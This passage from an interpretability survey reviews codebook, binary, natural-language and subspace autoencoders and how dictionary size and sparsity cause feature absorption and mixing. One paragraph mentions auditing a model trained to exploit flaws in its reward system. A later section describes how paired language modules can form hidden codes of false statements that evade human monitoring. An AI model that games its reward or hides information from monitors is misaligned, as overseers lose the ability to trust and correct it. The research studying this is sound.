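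One measure of the problem is perplexity, the effective number of entries in use. It is 400 if inputs are spread evenly over 400 entries, and 2 if they are split evenly between just two of them. Garg and colleagues, using RoBERTa on film reviews, measured a perplexity of 30 with 50 entries, 139 with 400 and 185 with 1,200. Tripling the codebook from 400 to 1,200 entries thus increased perplexity by only a third.

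They tried several remedies. During training, the method picks at random among the five nearest entries, favouring closer ones. This barely helped, giving a perplexity of 211, compared with 207 when it always picked the nearest. Changes to the encoder and the commitment loss had much larger effects. Letting the encoder replace the entire activation, instead of at most half of it, cut perplexity to 63, and raising the commitment loss weight from 0.1 to 1 cut it to 24.

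Unused entries do not always indicate failure. In the state-machine model, the first MLP codebook used only 11 of its 10,000 entries, but its input consisted of only ten digits. Tamkin and colleagues found that starting with a smaller codebook reduced accuracy, so spare entries seem to help during training even if the final model does not need them.

### Latents that are only on or off

Discarding activation strength has some advantages for interpretation. In a continuous latent, an activation of 0.52 could mean that a feature is weakly present, probably present or absent. Weak activations can also carry information that researchers overlook. An entry that is either selected or not avoids both problems.

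Some properties come in degrees, such as how positive a review is. A codebook can represent ten levels of one property with ten entries. For two such properties, it needs 20 entries if it can add entries together, and 100 if it can select only one at a time. Another option is to pair each entry with a small subspace that describes where an activation lies relative to that entry.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, make the latents of an otherwise ordinary autoencoder binary. Latent i is 1 if wᵢ·x is at least zero and 0 otherwise, so the decoder adds each active latent's direction at a fixed length. In the backward pass, they replace the gradient of this step function with the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve.

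Instead of limiting the number of active latents on each input, training penalises their entropy over a batch:

−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ),

where pᵢ is the share of inputs on which latent i is on. A latent that is on half the time adds 0.5 to this sum, and one that is on 1% of the time adds 0.07. A latent that is on 99% of the time adds only 0.01, so the penalty discourages unpredictable latents but tolerates some that are almost always on. A second penalty, on the covariance between latents, discourages them from duplicating one another. Real features can be correlated, however, so this term could also push latents away from them.

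The team compared the design with several sparse autoencoders at four layers of Llama 3.2-1B and one layer of Llama 3.2-3B. They counted a latent as active if it stood out on enough tokens, then had a language model describe what those tokens had in common. The interpretability score is the share of new tokens that fit the description. At layer 11 of the smaller model, the binary autoencoder had 5,464 active latents with an average score of 0.36, while a top-k autoencoder had 3,417 with an average of 0.44.

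The binary design had the most active latents in four of the five comparisons, but top-k had higher scores and lower reconstruction error in all five. Cho and colleagues suggest that the binary latents capture complex features that are hard to describe. The counts are difficult to compare because the team ranked binary latents by how unusual their state was and most of the others by activation size. Some of the competing autoencoders also seem to have trained badly, such as the gated one, which had only 17 active latents at layer 5.

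In another experiment, the team grouped the binary latents in fours and read each group as one number with 16 possible levels, keeping the number of decoder directions the same. Reconstruction error fell by 40%, and the number of active latents fell from 5,464 to 2,841. This fits the team's view that the original binary bottleneck causes continuous properties to be split over several on-off latents.

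### Writing the code in English

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced a bottleneck made of ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two language models, both initialised from the model under study:

- The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of it.
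- The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a vector. It consists of the model's layers up to the one under study, followed by a learned linear map and offset.

Training minimises the average of ‖h − AR(t)‖², where h is the activation scaled to length 1, t is the verbalizer's text and AR(t) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor can learn by ordinary gradient descent, but the verbalizer can't because choosing words is a discrete step, so it is trained with reinforcement learning instead of a straight-through estimator. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, each gets a higher reward the smaller its reconstruction error, and training makes the better ones more likely. A further penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from its starting point.

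The starting point matters because low reconstruction error doesn't require readable text. In early runs, some verbalizers produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The team therefore first trains both modules on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 lists what a language model might be tracking at the end of a passage. This stage typically leaves a fraction of 0.6–0.7 of the variance unexplained, and reinforcement learning lowers it to 0.2–0.4.

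A text bottleneck limits information only loosely. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 500-token description could in principle carry over 8,000 bits, compared with 91 for the 8 codebook entries. Fluent English carries far less, but the bottleneck still mainly constrains the form of the code rather than the amount of information. Text is attractive mainly because a person can read it directly, without collecting examples for thousands of latents.

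The team used five tasks with known answers, such as inferring a user's occupation from context, to test whether the descriptions became more informative during training. Scores rose for all three Claude models studied, though some gains were small, such as Claude Opus 4.6's rise from 83% to 86% on one classification task.

The descriptions also helped with practical investigations. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led the team to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. In a separate test, AI agents investigated a model deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its reward system. Agents with natural language autoencoders could find the root cause without access to the training data, but sparse autoencoders did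 not reliably help.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also document false statements in the descriptions. For example, the description for a text about a royal dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions. Such errors were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. The researchers also warn that the verbalizer, itself a capable language model, might infer things that the activation does not contain. A linear encoder has much less capacity for such inference.

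The compute required is another limitation. Reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, and each activation requires about 500 tokens of output.

### Reconstruction does not fix what the words mean

A reconstruction score cannot show that a description is true. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves this with a relabelling argument. Suppose the verbalizer swapped "French" and "German" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. The reconstructions would be the same as before, but a person reading the descriptions would be misled. Rotating PCA's axes similarly leaves its reconstruction error unchanged. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can contain enough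 information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

The Anthropic team looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so it depended little on exact wording. But these changes preserve false claims, so the check would miss a code made of them.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found such codes in small synthetic models where the true content was known. In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor learned to rely on some false statements. A separately trained reconstructor mostly did not use them, so they were a code specific to the two original modules.

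Dingeto tested a released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B by changing 1,517 specific claims in its text one at a time, and only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. The test is insensitive, so the true share is probably higher. Paraphrasing did little harm, but masking the content words ruined the reconstruction, which suggests that the general topic accounts for most of the reconstruction score.

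Denamganaï tested how useful the descriptions are by having a language model read one and pick out the true account of a conversation from versions with one or two altered claims. On a scale where 0% is the result with mismatched evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking, the reader scored 12% with descriptions for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% with those for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92–100% when it had the transcript instead. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which of several different conversations an activation came from.

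Some of the missing detail may never have been in the activation. In Dingeto's audit, linear classifiers recovered specific facts from Qwen's activations only about a third as accurately as the general topic. But in another of Denamganaï's tests, a hint in the prompt sometimes caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A linear classifier could detect this influence from the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

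## Selecting low-dimensional subspaces instead of single directions

A codebook entry contributes one fixed vector to a reconstruction, and a latent contributes one fixed direction. Both designs suit properties that are present or absent, or present to some degree. They are less suited to the day of the week if a language model arranges the seven days in a ring, because a ring spans two dimensions. Some recent bottlenecks therefore select small subspaces as whole units.

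### Days and months in a ring

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) define when a feature needs several dimensions. They call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its axes can split it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. A place's latitude and longitude might be independent, for example, while dog breeds, each with its own direction, never occur together. A ring fits neither case. A point on a circle of radius 1 has coordinates cos θ and sin θ, which are dependent, since if one is 1, the other must be 0.

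To find such features, the team grouped the decoder directions of trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by cosine similarity. It then reconstructed activations from one group at a time and examined the principal components of the result. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each lay in order around a ring. In Mistral 7B, the days and the months also formed rings. The team could not explain why it found so few other interpretable examples.

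They then tested whether models use the ring, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". At the token "Monday", they moved the activation to another day's position on the ring and set everything outside the ring's plane to its average over all prompts. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. A plane found from the SAE's decoder directions worked nearly as well as one fitted to the task. GPT-2 has the ring too, but it solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, so a ring can exist in a model that can't do this arithmetic.

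Models also don't necessarily calculate by moving around the ring. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked "what month is six months after August?", it first computes 6 + 8 = 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary addition, and then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant subspace from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". This is compatible with the earlier interventions, which changed the day or month that went into the sum.

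It is also doubtful whether the points between two days mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday, which suggested a continuous scale of time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B but found that clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours.

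When a prompt expressed doubt between two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the ring and stayed in line with one of the days. This looks more like seven separate states than a continuous circle. Seven ordinary latents could represent these states, with each latent's strength indicating certainty. The ring would then only describe how the latents' directions are related. Gupta and colleagues note that continuous quantities such as colour may behave differently.

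### How many directions a circle needs

Suppose a feature does fill a whole circle of radius 1, and an autoencoder may use only one non-negative latent at a time. The best reconstruction of a point is its projection onto the nearest decoder direction. If the angle between them is φ, the error is sin φ. With n evenly spaced directions, the largest possible angle is 180°/n, so the worst error is

sin(180°/n).

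Twelve directions leave a worst error of sin 15°, or about 26% of the activation's length. Reducing it to 5% takes 63 directions.

With two active latents, three directions at 120° to each other can reconstruct the circle perfectly, because every point lies between two of them. For example, the point at 30° is 1.15 times the direction at 0° plus 0.58 times the direction at 120°. A linear encoder followed by a ReLU can't compute these strengths exactly for every point on the circle. It can with four directions at right angles, where each latent gives the positive or negative part of one coordinate. A reader may then need two latents to locate a point.

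Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version of this trade-off. Suppose a feature of length t spans q dimensions, and at most k latents can be active, with k smaller than q. To keep every error below ε, the dictionary needs at least

N ≥ C (t/ε)^((q − k)/k)

decoder directions, where C does not depend on ε. For the circle with one active latent, the exponent is 1, so halving the error to 2.5% doubles the number of directions to 126. For a feature with six dimensions, the exponent is 5 with one active latent, 2 with two and 1 with three. Once six latents can be active, six directions reconstruct the feature exactly. The proof allows negative latents, which can use each direction both ways, so the circle would need only 32 directions for an error of 5%.

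The bound assumes that the feature fills a continuous patch of directions in its subspace, which is not true of seven separate weekday states or a thin curve winding through three dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi extend the result to activations that contain several features and noise, but k is then the total number of active latents. So for an autoencoder with 50 active latents, the extended bound gives no information about features with 50 dimensions or fewer.

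A tight budget can still cause problems in practice. In one synthetic test, each activation combined four features with between 1 and 16 dimensions. With k = 64, a top-k autoencoder used about two latents per dimension, or 8 for a four-dimensional feature and 32 for a sixteen-dimensional one. With k = 32, the four-dimensional features still used about 8 latents, but the sixteen-dimensional ones spread over 647 latents, and the autoencoder explained only 47% of the variance within their subspaces, down from 93%.

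As noted earlier, the L1 penalty favors extra directions within a subspace, and it does so even when enough latents can be active. One example is the point at 45° on the unit circle, with a penalty of λ = 0.1 and a factor of ½ on the squared error. Using the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the best code is (0.61, 0.61), which gives a loss of 0.131. A third latent pointing along the diagonal can represent the same point with a strength of 0.9, which gives a loss of 0.095. The third latent lowers the loss even though the two original directions already span the plane.

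Dalili and Mahdavi prove that any extra direction within the subspace lowers the average loss in this way. They assume a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, a dictionary of perpendicular directions, a penalty that is not too strong, and the best possible code for every input, which a real encoder only approximates. The proof does not cover top-k, which has no penalty on size.

### What ordinary autoencoders do with curved structures

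In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examine how trained autoencoders represent concepts whose activations lie along curves or surfaces, such as ages, temperatures, colours and years. In the best outcome, which they call capture, a small, fixed set of latents spans the whole structure. In shattering, separate latents cover separate stretches of it. In dilution, many redundant latents cover overlapping stretches, and no small set accounts for the whole.

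The synthetic data combined circles, spheres, helices and other shapes in a 128-dimensional space. Top-k autoencoders with 512 latents captured the shapes best when k was near 4. Smaller values of k led to shattering and larger values led to dilution, so allowing more active latents does not necessarily keep a feature in one group of latents.

The team then trained five autoencoder designs on Llama-3.1-8B: L1, JumpReLU, top-k, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries. For each concept, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. On average, the explained variance kept rising even when there were many more latents than dimensions in the structure, a sign of dilution. For the concept of calendar years, most of the autoencoders had some latents that responded to the last digit, and so were active once every ten years,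 and others that carried information about the decade.

These autoencoders had 64 to 256 active latents, far more than one ring or colour surface needs, so the covering bound does not require them to fragment such structures. Competition from other features may still leave only a few latents for each structure. The L1 result could also explain the fragmentation, but only for one of the five designs.

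If the latents for a structure are scattered, a researcher has to group them back together. Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways of doing this, using the three most relevant latents for each of three concepts: colours, days and temperature. Cosine similarity between decoder directions, which Engels and colleagues had used to find the rings, did not separate the concepts. Statistics on which latents are active together worked better. One such method was an Ising model, which estimates whether one latent being active makes another more or less likely to be active, after accounting for all the others. Negative links are useful because latents for Monday and Tuesday may belong to the same structure but rarely be active together.

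A search based on the Ising model recovered colours, temperature and political bias without labels. It also found a structure for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. But the team considers grouping latents after training an unreliable workaround, because many latents respond to a mixture of things.

### Selecting groups of directions

Dalili and Mahdavi build the grouping into the autoencoder. Their subspace-aware sparse autoencoder, SASA, divides the latents into groups of r and processes an activation x as follows:

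1. For each group g, compute a short code p_g = E_g x, a list of r numbers that can be positive or negative.
2. Measure the length of each code, ‖p_g‖.
3. Keep the s groups with the longest codes and set the rest to zero.
4. Add D_g p_g over the groups that remain, where the columns of D_g are the group's decoder directions.

For example, suppose two groups have the codes (3, 4) and (4.5, 0), and s = 1. Their lengths are 5 and 4.5, so SASA keeps both numbers in the first group. Ordinary top-k selection with k = 1 would keep only the 4.5.

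Not every feature needs all r dimensions, so the training loss includes a penalty on rank:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum over groups of the singular values of D_g E_g).

The singular values measure how strongly a group passes on each of its independent directions. Penalising their sum works like an L1 penalty on a group's dimensions and pushes the unneeded ones towards zero. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, the best solution sends almost every activation to the same group if the group is wide enough and the penalty is not too strong. They leave open the case of several simultaneous features.

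The GPT-2 experiments compared SASA with three other designs, each with 24,576 decoder directions and 120 active latents. SASA's directions were divided into 4,096 groups of six, with 20 groups active. The experiments measured absorption for the first letters of words and for ten families of concepts, such as weekdays and countries. Absorption occurs when a general latent fails to fire on inputs where a more specific latent has taken over its content.

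| Design | Loss recovered | Absorption, first letters | Absorption, concept families | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 99.6% | 21.7% | 52.7% | 86.3% |
| BatchTopK | 99.7% | 25.3% | 55.2% | 87.7% |
| Matryoshka | 99.6% | 37.5% | 46.4% | 88.4% |
| SASA | 98.7% | 11.3% | 23.9% | 83.2% |

*The description score measures how well a written description predicts when a latent or group is active. Lower absorption is better.*

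SASA roughly halved absorption, but its reconstructions lost three to four times as much of the model's performance as those of the other designs. Its performance drop was larger with fewer active latents. In a dictionary half as wide with 30 active latents, and therefore only five active groups, SASA recovered 95.8% of the loss, while the other designs recovered about 98.7%.

The comparison on concept families also favours SASA, because it scores a whole group of six SASA directions against individual latents from the other designs. The first-letter test scores individual latents in every design, and SASA's advantage on it depended on the settings. With 60 active latents, BatchTopK had slightly less absorption than SASA (9.1% compared with 10.7%).

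A fairer test allowed every design the same number of decoder directions and measured how accurately a classifier could identify the member of a family, such as which weekday a text mentions. With up to six directions, SASA reached 86.2% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for BatchTopK, the best alternative. With up to 24, they reached 94.8% and 86.7%. The ordinary autoencoder captured much of the same information but spread it over more latents.

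On Mistral-7B, SASA was compared with the L1-type autoencoder from the work on rings. SASA had half as many decoder directions and 80 active latents instead of 285, yet it recovered slightly more of the loss (95.1% compared with 94.1%). First-letter absorption fell from 66.1% to 25.9%. However, the older autoencoder is a weaker baseline than the designs in the GPT-2 test, and the two were trained on different data, so this result does not show that SASA avoids the reconstruction penalty.

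In Mistral-7B, a single SASA group represented all twelve months in calendar order around a ring. In sentences that called for a month, removing the subspace of the group that best detected months lowered the model's probability of naming one from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. In sentences without a month, adding twice the group's average contribution for months raised the probability from 5.6% to 78.7%. These interventions do not test whether a position on the ring determines which month the model names.

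### Regions with their own subspaces

SASA's subspaces all pass through the same origin, and an activation can combine several of them. *From Directions to Regions* instead divides activation space into regions, each with its own centre and subspace, much like a codebook whose entries come with local directions. The method, a mixture of factor analyzers, applies the factor analysis model separately in each region j:

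x = μ_j + Λ_j f + ε,

where μ_j is the region's centroid, Λ_j holds ten directions of local variation, and f and ε are the factors and the noise, as before.

The model assigns activations to regions by likelihood, so the nearest centroid does not always win. The share of an activation that goes to region j is

π_j p(x | j) ÷ (sum of π_i p(x | i) over all regions i),

where π_j is the region's overall frequency and p(x | j) is the probability density of x in that region. Suppose region A has its centroid at (0, 0), with a variance of 9 horizontally and 1 vertically. Region B has its centroid at (3, 2.5), with a variance of 1 both ways, and the two regions are equally common. The activation (3, 0) is closer to B's centroid, but A gets a share of 82% because A extends a long way in that direction.

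The team trained mixtures with 1,000 to 32,000 regions on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Some regions were narrow. One covered the word "National", and its local directions separated the word's use in the names of historic registers, sports leagues and political bodies. Other regions covered broad themes such as film genres. Larger concepts often stretched over several neighbouring regions, so a region is not necessarily a complete feature either.

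The team used the MIB benchmark's swap tests to check whether these parts locate what a model uses. The table gives the scores for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Property | Principal components | SAE latents | Mixture | Original coordinates | DAS subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
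| Position of a multiple-choice answer | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

On the three properties of cities, the mixture nearly matched distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns its subspace from labels. It did much worse on the position of an answer. On Gemma-2-2B, using only the centroids barely changed the scores for cities but cut the score for answer position from 80 to 39. This suggests that the model represents a city's continent by the region of activation space, while its representation of answer position also depends on variation within the region. The comparison with the SAEs favored the mixtures, which were trained on the benchmark's own training data, while the SAEs were general-purpose.

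To steer the models, the team moved activations part of the way towards a centroid. A language model rated the resulting text for fluency and for how well it matched the intended concept. The centroids' median score was about double that of SAE latents on Gemma-2-2B and about a third higher on Llama-3.1-8B, except at layer 8. The centroids also beat difference in means, which uses labelled examples, in most settings. Prompting and ReFT-r1, which learns steering directions from labels, both worked better than the centroids.

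The team also checked how much of each decomposition a person could understand. On average, 75% of an SAE's active latents were not interpretable from the context. Weighted by size, interpretable parts made up 29% of the SAE decompositions and 96% of the mixture decompositions.

However, these two figures come from different tests. An SAE latent passed if its published description related to the text, so a poor description could make a good latent fail. The mixture has only two parts to interpret, the centroid and the local offset. The offset passed if the activation's nearest neighbours in the subspace shared a concept that distant activations lacked. The gap is large enough to suggest a real difference in readability, but its exact size depends on these criteria.

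### Unidentified axes and the choice of rank

A subspace can capture a whole feature even if its individual axes are not interpretable. Rotating the axes of a SASA group by R changes D_g to D_g R and E_g to RᵀE_g, but leaves the reconstruction, the length of the group's code and the rank penalty unchanged. The local directions of a mixture can be rotated in the same way, as can the axes of a subspace found by principal component analysis. A single number in a group's code therefore may not mean anything by itself, and Dalili and Mahdavi often had to inspect plots to interpret a group.

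A group can also hold more than one feature. One group in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, which occupied different parts of its six dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi fitted a projection to the calendar order to display the months as a circle. The group evidently contains information about that order, but someone who did not expect a circle might have missed it.

Researchers must also choose the number of dimensions per group. With L0 fixed, wider groups mean fewer active groups. The best width depends on which features a researcher cares about. On GPT-2, with 12,288 decoder directions and 30 active latents, reducing the group width from six dimensions to two lowered absorption for first letters from 14.9% to 7.7%, but raised it for concept families from 7.9% to 19.3%. Loss recovered rose from 95.8% to 96.8%.

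The mixtures use ten dimensions for every region, a compromise between capturing local variation and keeping training feasible. SASA uses a rank penalty to adapt the number of dimensions to each feature, but the penalty only partly succeeds. In a synthetic test with groups of ten, the groups that represented a one-dimensional feature had an average effective rank of 7.1 without the penalty and 4.2 with it. A group's rank can therefore be much higher than the number of dimensions its feature has.

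## How dictionary size and the number of active latents change what is learned

The number of dimensions per group matters only in designs that select subspaces, but every sparse design needs a dictionary size and a number of active latents (L0). The researcher sets L0 directly, as in top-k, or through a penalty. A dictionary that is too small blends features together. If it is large but very sparse, its general latents tend to miss some inputs on which they should activate.

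### Splitting, absorption and mixing

Suppose a language model has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "snake". The second never occurs without the first, so the two form a hierarchy, with "starts with S" as the parent and "snake" as the child. An autoencoder can misrepresent this pair in several ways:

- In splitting, several latents share the parent feature. One might respond to words with a lowercase s and another to words with a capital S, so "snake" and "Snake" activate different latents.
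- In absorption, a latent responds to words that start with S but stays silent on "snake", because the "snake" latent also supplies the "starts with S" direction.
- In feature mixing, or hedging, the decoder direction of the "starts with S" latent points partly towards "snake", so it adds some snake content to every word that starts with S.

Splitting is often harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate latents for lowercase and capital L in Gemma 2 2B, which a researcher can easily identify and combine. Features that span several dimensions can also cause splitting. Absorption is harder to notice. The examples that most strongly activate the general "starts with S" latent all start with S, so looking at them doesn't reveal that other words starting with S fail to activate it.

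### Why sparsity rewards absorption

In this example, the two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with strength 1. The activation is then (1, 1) for "snake" and (1, 0) for any other S word. The sample has 100 words that start with S, and 20 of them are "snake" (far more than in real text). With one latent per feature, "snake" activates two latents and every other word activates one, for a total of 120.

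An absorbing dictionary keeps the first decoder direction, (1, 0), but points the second along (0.71, 0.71). Its encoder computes

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(1.41x₂).

For "snake", these give 0 and 1.41, and 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) is (1, 1). For the other words, they give 1 and 0. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the total number of active latents falls from 120 to 100, and the sum that L1 penalises falls from 120 to 108. Shi and colleagues present the general result that absorption in such a hierarchy lowers the sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction. Top-k has no sparsity penalty, but absorption frees a place on "snake" that another latent can use to lower the reconstruction error.

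A strong penalty can also remove the child features. *HiPACE* (2026) considers a family, such as fruits, with k children active at once. One shared latent for the family is cheaper than k separate ones if the penalty λ exceeds

α²k ÷ (k − 1),

where α is the size of what distinguishes each child from the shared direction. With two children and α = 0.5, this happens above λ = 0.5. The paper calls this absorption too, although here the general direction survives and the specific ones disappear.

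### Missing words in Gemma's first-letter latents

Chanin and colleagues first trained an L1 autoencoder with four latents on four synthetic features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the autoencoder learned the absorbing solution for that pair and recovered the other two correctly.

They then examined public autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. First letters make a convenient test because the correct answer is known for every word. One latent in layer 3 detected S words with an F1 score of 0.81 but did not activate on "short". A latent specific to that word activated instead. The decoder direction of the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction that a linear classifier used to detect S words. This was about a fifth of the main latent's similarity, but the "short"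 latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the classifier's direction.

To check that the model used this information, the team asked it for the first letter of "short" and set the "short" latent to zero. This latent had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for the correct letter. After they removed the classifier's direction from the latent, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect.

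The team's absorption rate measures how often this happens. For each letter, they collected the words that a linear classifier recognised but the main latents missed. They counted a word as absorbed if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and pointed at least slightly in the classifier's direction. The rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the classifier recognised.

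Every language model autoencoder tested showed absorption, including L1 and top-k ones trained for the study. The rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. The measured rate probably underestimates the problem, because it misses cases where a general latent is weakened but still active, and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction.

L0 also affected the kind of error. At low L0, the main latents were rarely active on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. At high L0, they missed few of the right words but were often active on wrong ones. Average F1 scores were highest with an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half, but no autoencoder matched the linear classifier.

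### Mixing in narrow dictionaries

Suppose the dictionary has room for only one latent for the "snake" pair. If that latent points along (1, 0), it reconstructs the 80 other words exactly and leaves a squared error of 1 on each "snake", or 20 in total. Tilting it to (0.97, 0.23) adds an error of about 0.05 to each other word but lowers the error on each "snake" to 0.55. The total falls to 15.3, so minimising reconstruction error favours the mixed latent.

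In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained a one-latent autoencoder with the same proportions, and it learned roughly the same tilt. A stronger L1 penalty did not help, because the tilted latent is active on the same inputs as the correct one would be.

Mixing can also occur without a hierarchy. When the two features were positively correlated, mixing appeared with a weak L1 penalty but not with a strong one. When they were negatively correlated, the latent gained a negative component of the missing feature. In both cases, an autoencoder with a latent for each feature learned both correctly.

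To look for mixing in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained autoencoders and continued training. If an old latent had mixed in a feature that a new latent now represents, the old latent's decoder direction should lose that component. Absorption mainly changes the general latent's encoder, so a change in its decoder direction suggests mixing. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved within the subspace of the new ones, compared with a random subspace. They also trained copies without the extra latents for the same time, to exclude changes that would have happened anyway.

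On Gemma 2 2B, this movement was far larger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer. It shrank as width increased but was still above zero at 65,536, the largest width tested. In one case, the new latent responded to stylesheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link to stylesheets. Making a dictionary narrower to reduce absorption is therefore likely to increase mixing.

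### Mixing when too few latents are active

A dictionary can have a latent for every feature and still mix features together if L0 is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed this with five synthetic features, each present on 40% of inputs, so two were present on average. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then initialized another autoencoder with the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from the correct solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a component of the correlated one. When the correlations were negative, the component was negative too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry could similarly contain a negative component of Harry Potter.

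In the team's earlier example with 50 correlated features, an L0 of 11, the average number of features present, recovered every feature. An L0 of 18 still left many latents correct, but an L0 of 5 degraded all of them. Autoencoders that started with too high an L0 recovered when the team lowered it to 11, while those that started too low kept many incorrect latents after the team raised it.

This is a problem for the usual way of comparing designs, which is to plot reconstruction against L0. With an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained autoencoders explained more than twice as much variance as the true dictionary, although their latents barely resembled the features. A training method that found the true dictionary would therefore rank below these autoencoders on such a plot at that L0.

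### Looking for a suitable L0

In a real language model, nobody knows how many features are present on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect test. Most features are absent from any given activation, so most decoder directions in a good dictionary should be nearly perpendicular to it. Mixed directions overlap with many more activations. The test works as follows:

1. Subtract the decoder's constant vector from each of B activations, and take the dot product of each result with every decoder direction.
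2. Sort all these values from largest to smallest.
3. Read off the value at position q × B, where q is well above any plausible L0. About half the width works well.

A lower score suggests less mixing. For example, with two activations, four latents and q = 2, the score is the fourth-largest value. A clean dictionary might give (3, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0), for a score of 0. A mixed one might give (3, 0.6, 0.6, 0) and (0.4, 2, 0, 0.4), for a score of 0.6.

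On the data with 50 features, the score was lowest at the correct L0 of 11. The next tests used autoencoders with 32,768 latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma, the score was lowest at an L0 of 200–250. At layer 5 of Gemma and layer 7 of Llama, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents to perform over 100 tasks also did best near these L0 values. This agreement supports the test because classifier performance measures something different from the score.

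Most of the public autoencoders whose L0 the team could look up had an L0 below 100, so they conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse. The evidence that a very low L0 does harm is stronger than the evidence for a specific target, which comes from three layers of two small models. The right value probably varies with the model, the layer and the width. At layer 5 of Gemma, the score was almost flat above an L0 of 200 and had no clear minimum.

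There may be no single correct L0. Some latents seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. The first-letter latents in Gemma 2 2B did best at an L0 of 25–100, well below the values that suited the larger set of tasks.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the loss to protect general latents. Their design, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts the latents in a fixed order and chooses several cut-off points. The latents before each cut-off, called a prefix, must reconstruct the activation on their own. The loss is

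sum over cut-offs m of ‖x − x̂_m‖², where x̂_m = c + z₁d₁ + … + z_m d_m,

plus the usual auxiliary loss for dead latents.

Suppose the first prefix contains the "starts with S" latent, and the "snake" latent comes later. If the "starts with S" latent is inactive on "snake", the first prefix reconstructs none of (1, 1) and has a squared error of 2, compared with 1 if the latent is active. Absorption still uses one fewer active latent on "snake", but it now increases the error of the first prefix.

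The team trained Matryoshka autoencoders with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They used five prefixes, the smallest with 2,048 latents, and selected active latents with BatchTopK. The table compares them with ordinary BatchTopK autoencoders at an L0 of 40 on tests from SAEBench.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
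| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

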